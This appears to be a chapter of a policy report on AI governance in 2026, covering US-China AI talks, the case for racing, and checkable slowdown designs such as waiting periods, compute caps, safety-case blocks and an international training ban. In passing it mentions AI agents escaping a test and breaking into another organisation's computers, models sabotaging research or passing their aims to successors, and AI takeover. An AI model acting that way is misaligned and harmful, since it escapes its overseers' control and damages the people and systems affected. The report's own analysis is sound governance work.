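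Each government suspected that the campaign was a trick to help the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that Trump called the fear of AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China the advantage, while the Chinese leadership and state media thought that Amodei wanted to give the advantage to the United States. Their reactions show how hard it is for private companies to start a slowdown between states, because each government judges the proposal by who made it and who might gain.

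Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese State Council published almost the same text but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". Xinhua, the official news agency, also used "AI" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House had said that both countries agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

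Chinese accounts give more of what the leaders said. Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, that they should jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI "must be kept under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that Trump replied that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation. This is the Chinese state's summary of his words, but in public during the visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted.

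The incident channel, which journalists compared to the Cold War hotline, could still be valuable. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the American government. A quick explanation could stop them from retaliating, but they would have to believe it, and the American government could give one only if the company had reported the accident promptly. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

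Bessent described the talks in more detail on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development. Shared testing methods might eventually make such a commitment easier to reach, since the two governments would have less to disagree about if they measured danger in the same way.

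Trump's own language softened that month, from denying the danger to accepting modest precautions. "I don't mind guardrails", he said in early November, provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported. His condition about China had not changed, so any measure that would substantially slow the United States still depends on what China does.

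He met Xi again in Shenzhen the same day. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, which goes further than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons. Both governments have reasons to keep this promise, because generals do not want machines to start wars by mistake, but compliance would be hard to check. Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why the leaders could reach it, whereas a limit on training new models would directly affect competition.

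### The case for pressing on

Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous can still make a good argument for continuing at full speed. The argument can start from the belief that someone will build very powerful AI soon, and that it matters a great deal who does it first. China is a one-party state that censors and closely monitors its citizens. Better AI would make censorship and surveillance easier, both in China and in countries that bought Chinese systems. If the first country to build very powerful AI could dominate the rest, perhaps permanently, a Chinese victory might be nearly as bad as an AI catastrophe and a good deal more likely. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, shares much of this fear.

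A lead also makes caution possible, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so faster work now could allow slower work later, when the systems are more dangerous and researchers have more to learn from them. The leader can also bargain from a stronger position, as the United States did over nuclear tests in 1958. According to AsiaOne, Bessent gives the more immediate reason that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. A hospital, for example, needs the strongest available model to find the holes in its software before an attacker does.

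The United States may find it easier to recover from racing unnecessarily than from slowing down by mistake. It can still negotiate with China if it keeps going and then learns that China isn't racing. But if it slows down while China is hiding a large project, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program Biopreparat, it may be unable to recover.

This last step is the weakest, because the argument assumes that a lost lead is permanent but a lost chance to make AI safe is recoverable. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence could escape control would call racing the irreversible choice. The bargaining argument also supports building up a lead only if the leader eventually uses it to work on safety or trades it for an agreement, and companies and presidents will always have reasons to put this off.

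The rest of the case for full speed is strong, but it supports staying ahead more than going as fast as possible. A country with a seven-month lead could spend two of those months on safety and still be five months ahead. The case for full speed is strongest if the lead is very short or recursive self-improvement is about to start, but imminent self-improvement also makes an accident more likely.

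### Would fewer rules make anyone safer?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Congress came close to acting on this belief in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban never became law. Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris the same year that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security matters most, and asks whether removing rules improves it. It would do so only if deregulation created a lasting lead, rules slowed companies down a lot, and the extra speed made the country safer overall.

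He rejects the first condition because AI spreads easily. If a lead disappears within months, a country that abolishes a safety rule to get one has permanently given up the rule for a brief advantage. The evidence from model comparisons supports him, but compute is a partial exception because data centres can't be copied like software. His argument also poses a problem for supporters of a unilateral pause, because if rivals can quickly erase a lead, the leader has little time to pause.

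On the second condition, Abiri says that companies report working faster when the rules are clear, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD rather than killing the car industry. One of the reviews he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, and the same may be true of many AI rules. A rule that slowed development by 2% would set a company back about a week a year, which is trivial beside a lead of seven months. But some precautions, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, are much more burdensome, and a six-month pause would set a company back six months. Abiri's argument therefore supports audits, incident reports and security standards better than it supports a pause.

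His third objection is the most important. In the near term he worries about cyberattacks and mass disinformation, later about engineered diseases used as weapons, and eventually about AGI that nobody can control. A lead over China does not protect Americans from any of these if an American model causes them. If a terrorist uses an American chatbot to design a virus, the fact that a Chinese chatbot would have been less helpful protects no one. American rules do nothing about dangerous Chinese models, as a supporter of racing could point out. That is a reason to want an agreement with China, but a poor reason to drop a rule that makes American models safer at little expense.

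Some rules would also protect the American lead. A trained model is a file, and a spy who copied it could give China in a day what had taken an American company months to develop. A government that only wanted to stay ahead would therefore still have reason to make its companies secure their models, even if doing so slowed them down.

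## Designs for a slowdown that can be checked

A law or treaty to slow AI development has to limit something that outsiders can check. Nobody can measure the speed of AI research directly, so the main designs limit things that affect it: when a company may use a new model for research, how much compute it may spend on research, whether it may go ahead before showing that a model is safe, and how large a training run may be. The weakest design would delay AI development by a few weeks, and the strongest might delay it by decades. All of them depend on knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for.

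### Amodei's five principles

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace without saying how much slower. He gave some numbers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, which also set out five principles for a federal law:

1. Risk assessment. Companies assess the dangers each time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
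2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. A speed limit. A waiting period keeps companies from reaching full recursive self-improvement.
5. Pacing. The law also slows the frontier more generally.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. States could still pass stricter laws. A company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness, which Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

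Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It has delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks and begun working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it will also try a 14-day waiting period.

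### A waiting period

During a waiting period, a company may not use its new model to make future models more capable, but it can still test the model and sell it. Amodei proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Companies have used models for years to do small jobs such as writing code to filter data, and they may soon have one that can build its successor alone. It is hard to say where between these two the danger starts, which was also a problem for Hendrycks's proposed red line. A waiting period avoids the question because it delays all use of a new model to improve later ones, including for small jobs.

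A forum post, annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), explains how an auditor could check that a company waits before using a new model internally. The company sends the auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Until the waiting period ends, staff may use that version only for safety tests. The wait could begin at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a harmful model already causing damage. The company may keep training in the meantime, because a ban on training would encourage it to save fewer versions for testing and would let unused research pile up.

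The hash identifies the model the company registered, which may not be the one its chips are running. A company could run the new model on chips the auditor didn't know about. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could also get customers to do the research and pass back the results, or use a rival's latest model. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a large improvement as several small ones.

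The wait sets a company back fairly little because research continues with the previous model. Suppose that each new model doubles the speed of research, and that developing a model takes 12 months at the original speed. Once the first new model is in use, its successor takes six months. With a two-month wait, researchers do a sixth of the work at the old speed and the rest in five months, so the successor takes seven months instead of six. The model after that takes four months instead of three, which adds another month of delay. If each model were only slightly better than the last, the wait would cause much less delay.

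The AI Futures Project has a far more detailed model of this loop, in which chips, people and AI models improve AI software, and better AI models then do more of the research. Lifland used it to estimate how much time Amodei's proposals would gain:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
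| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of simulated delays that vary widely, and Lifland describes the estimates for 60 to 90 days as highly uncertain. The figures are also generous, because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. A rule that applied only to large improvements would probably produce shorter delays.

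In the same model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime and the run starts with better methods. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. The delay in capabilities is a poor measure of the postponement's value, however, since Anthropic's purpose was to improve its security and the model's alignment.

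Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their results broadly agree with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because any mistake in the model would affect both. Even the 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year, compared with the extra year or two Amodei had hoped in September to gain.

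The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14 days almost insultingly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, and multiplies six by 14 to get a total delay of 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because this assumes that nobody makes progress during each wait. He also objects that Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days but will not do so alone. The race argument predicts this reluctance, because a company with a lead of a few months would lose little of it by voluntarily waiting two weeks but could lose much of it by waiting two or three months for each model.

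A longer wait would do more, and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests about nine months. The extra time would also let people study each model for longer before it was in a position to sabotage research or pass on its own aims to its successor.

### A cap on research compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning any work that makes models more capable. Their example shows how a company might divide its compute before and after:

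| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer activity that the company trains on | 66% | 20% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would log everything its chips do, including who started each job, which chips it used and for how long. AI models and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal penalties, ideally similar to those for misleading investors.

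A company could cheat by renting undeclared chips or by giving capabilities research another name. Even honest staff would struggle to classify some projects, because an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Dean and Larsen count such work as capabilities research, which closes a loophole but means that some safety work could use up part of the cap.

They do not think their basic auditing method could withstand serious attempts to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap could secretly use 21%. That would weaken the cap, but 21% would still be a large cut from 66%.

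Lifland and colleagues propose an alternative that requires less judgment. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would not have to decide whether each project was really about safety, since a company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. A government could also impose a temporary pause by raising the customers' share to 100%, which Lifland and colleagues think the United States could do with almost no preparation.

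A cap would gain more time than Amodei's waiting period. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog post with the same title, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", in which AI research rapidly speeds itself up. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo, recommends combining a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait matters more later, when AI models do most of the research.

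The company would give up progress on its next models but could serve many more customers. In the table, compute for other customers rises to about 2.7 times its previous level. That could bring in a lot of money while demand exceeds supply, but prices would probably fall if every company moved its chips to customers at once.

Safety research could instead take compute from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to compare this with taking compute from capabilities research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capabilities research delays better models. In one case, development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and moving more compute from customers to safety research early lowers this to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by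 less than one additional percentage point.

If Gan is right, safety research provides most of the benefit and the delay adds little. The result depends on how much extra compute improves safety, which nobody knows. More chips would help less if researchers need years to understand a problem. A 51% chance of catastrophe would still be a good reason to look for a better option.

Some opponents of a cap worry mainly about China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) answers that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers and workers. The advantage would be smaller if China pooled its chips while American companies competed with each other.

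### A block until safety is shown

A government could also bar a company from training or using a model until the company shows that the model is safe enough. OpenAI's planned safety cases are a private version of this. Amodei favours "blocking the training or deployment of models" that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Lifland and colleagues propose that outside assessors estimate the danger from each company and that the law limit it, for example to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. That limit would still allow a risk of about 11% a year. They consider such a system ideal, if well run, because a company could go faster by making its models safer. Competitors would have reason to agree on a safer algorithm even if it needed ten times as much compute, whereas under a simple cap they would get no credit for doing so.

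But nobody can measure such risks precisely. One assessor might put a model's risk at 0.1% and another at 5%, and a company would prefer the first. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. An official could also abuse the rule by blocking a company for political reasons or approving a friend's dangerous model. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable, but would still give the government the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. He prefers compute caps for now.

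A rule that blocked only training would let research continue. The result would be what Lifland calls a "software overhang", a store of better methods that the company could use all at once when it got permission to train. A spy could steal these methods in the meantime. Soviet weapons designers built up a similar store of ideas during the test moratorium. To prevent an overhang, the government would have to limit research too, and auditors would again need to know how the company used its chips.

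The time gained depends on the standard companies must meet. A lenient standard gains no time, while one that no company can meet amounts to an indefinite pause. It is therefore hard to predict how burdensome complying will be, and a company that expects to fail has a strong reason to dispute the test.

### Two plans for the whole world

A country can impose any of these rules on its own, but only until its lead runs out. A joint halt by the United States and China could last longer. But in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI expect another country to catch up in a couple of years if nobody enforces the halt elsewhere. Their draft agreement is meant to last as long as necessary, possibly decades.

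The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and bring in as many other countries as they could. It limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need permission and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek's R1. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could own more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would pass the lower limit in about a week but take two years to reach the upper one.

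The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheating harder to detect. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, the others could disrupt its project, a last resort that resembles MAIM. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and governments had dealt with other dangers, such as misuse.

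They accept that their plan has major drawbacks. It would delay useful technology, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and give governments powers they could abuse. They reply to the last objection that a company controlling a superintelligence might put far more power in the hands of one to ten people. They also say the political will for the agreement does not exist, so they suggest starting with small steps to build trust.

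Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, companies in several countries would continue to build more capable models, but slowly and under checks. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify that it had done so. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story about what the world should do, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

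Plan A is less demanding than a halt, because companies could keep developing AI and countries would not have to agree that superintelligence was too dangerous to build. But it would have to keep working as models became more dangerous, and negotiators would have to keep agreeing on how fast development should go. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, the people who wrote it think that it or something like it has a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen.

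### Which checks exist now

Governments could quickly start tracking new chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity use and inspections of suspicious sites. They do not think voluntary reports would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

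Inspectors can also enter a data centre, count the chips and monitor them, if its owner and government agree. This needs no new technology, but Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. That access raises the same fear of spying that made it so hard to agree on inspections of nuclear tests.

Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. Inspectors first have to find out whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. A company can keep logs, but a rival government would want proof that they were complete. The most useful tools would be tamper-resistant devices in the chips that reported forbidden training without revealing the company's secrets. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues said that such technical solutions were at an early stage, and that owners might evade some of them by refusing to update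 a chip's software. Rival states would probably need years of tests before they trusted the devices enough to do without inspectors.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The wait for reliable equipment might therefore be a bigger problem than its price.

Outside evaluators already work with some companies. They are well placed to notice when a company labels capabilities research as safety research, but they can't see a secret project in another building.

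Whistleblowers can reveal work that evaluators never see. California protects employees of frontier AI companies who report certain serious dangers. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to interview researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. An employee of a secret state project would risk far more by speaking out. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept its scale secret for years despite its huge staff.

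A partial slowdown could begin with existing tools. Auditors could check a company's logs, inspectors could visit known data centres, and governments could trace new chips. An international halt that had to hold for decades against determined cheating would need better tools or much more intrusive inspections.

### Better algorithms

A limit on compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then achieve it without needing permission under the draft agreement. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is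 possible.

Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt could make a permitted training run dangerous before anyone changed the rules. A new approach that didn't depend on huge amounts of computing would be even worse.

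Scher and colleagues reply that the agreement must restrict research as well as compute. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. These checks would make new ideas harder to use but would not stop people from developing them, since a few people with a small computer can do useful work that satellites and electricity meters will not detect.

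The small number of skilled researchers is also becoming less useful to inspectors, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. If AI models can do more of the research, inspectors cannot find forbidden work just by tracking human experts, and would also have to monitor how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that models able to automate AI research would require more intrusive controls. Their design therefore becomes harder to carry out the longer governments wait.

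Plan A would have the same problem, but companies would still be learning what new methods could do. Regulators could test the models and slow development if capabilities rose faster than expected. Under a halt, a secret breakthrough might go unnoticed until someone used it.

### Hidden sites

The other main objection is that a country could build a data centre in secret. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. They add that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared projects. This is a good defence of Plan A, as long as the declared projects are not moving too slowly. It does not work for a halt, because the declared projects would be standing still and a hidden project could catch up given enough time.

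Suppose a hidden project has 1% of the world's AI compute. If algorithms keep improving at the rate above, in a little over four years it could do what would take all of the world's AI compute today. This is why Scher and colleagues care about the total number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's supply, and want governments to find the ones already in use. They also need their ban on research, because without better algorithms the hidden project would remain far behind.

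They thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI sites probably did not exist, but that governments might build them as they came to see what was at stake. A large site needs a lot of electricity, chips and skilled staff, and each gives foreign intelligence agencies a chance to notice it. A small site is easier to hide but takes longer to produce anything dangerous. Governments would therefore not have to find every chip at once, as long as they found the larger sites early and kept looking.

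A country could also cheat openly by leaving the agreement and restarting its data centres. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, that country might build a superintelligence before the others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the others a decade or more to respond, but it would also take away the AI that people already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors and the threat of enforcement.
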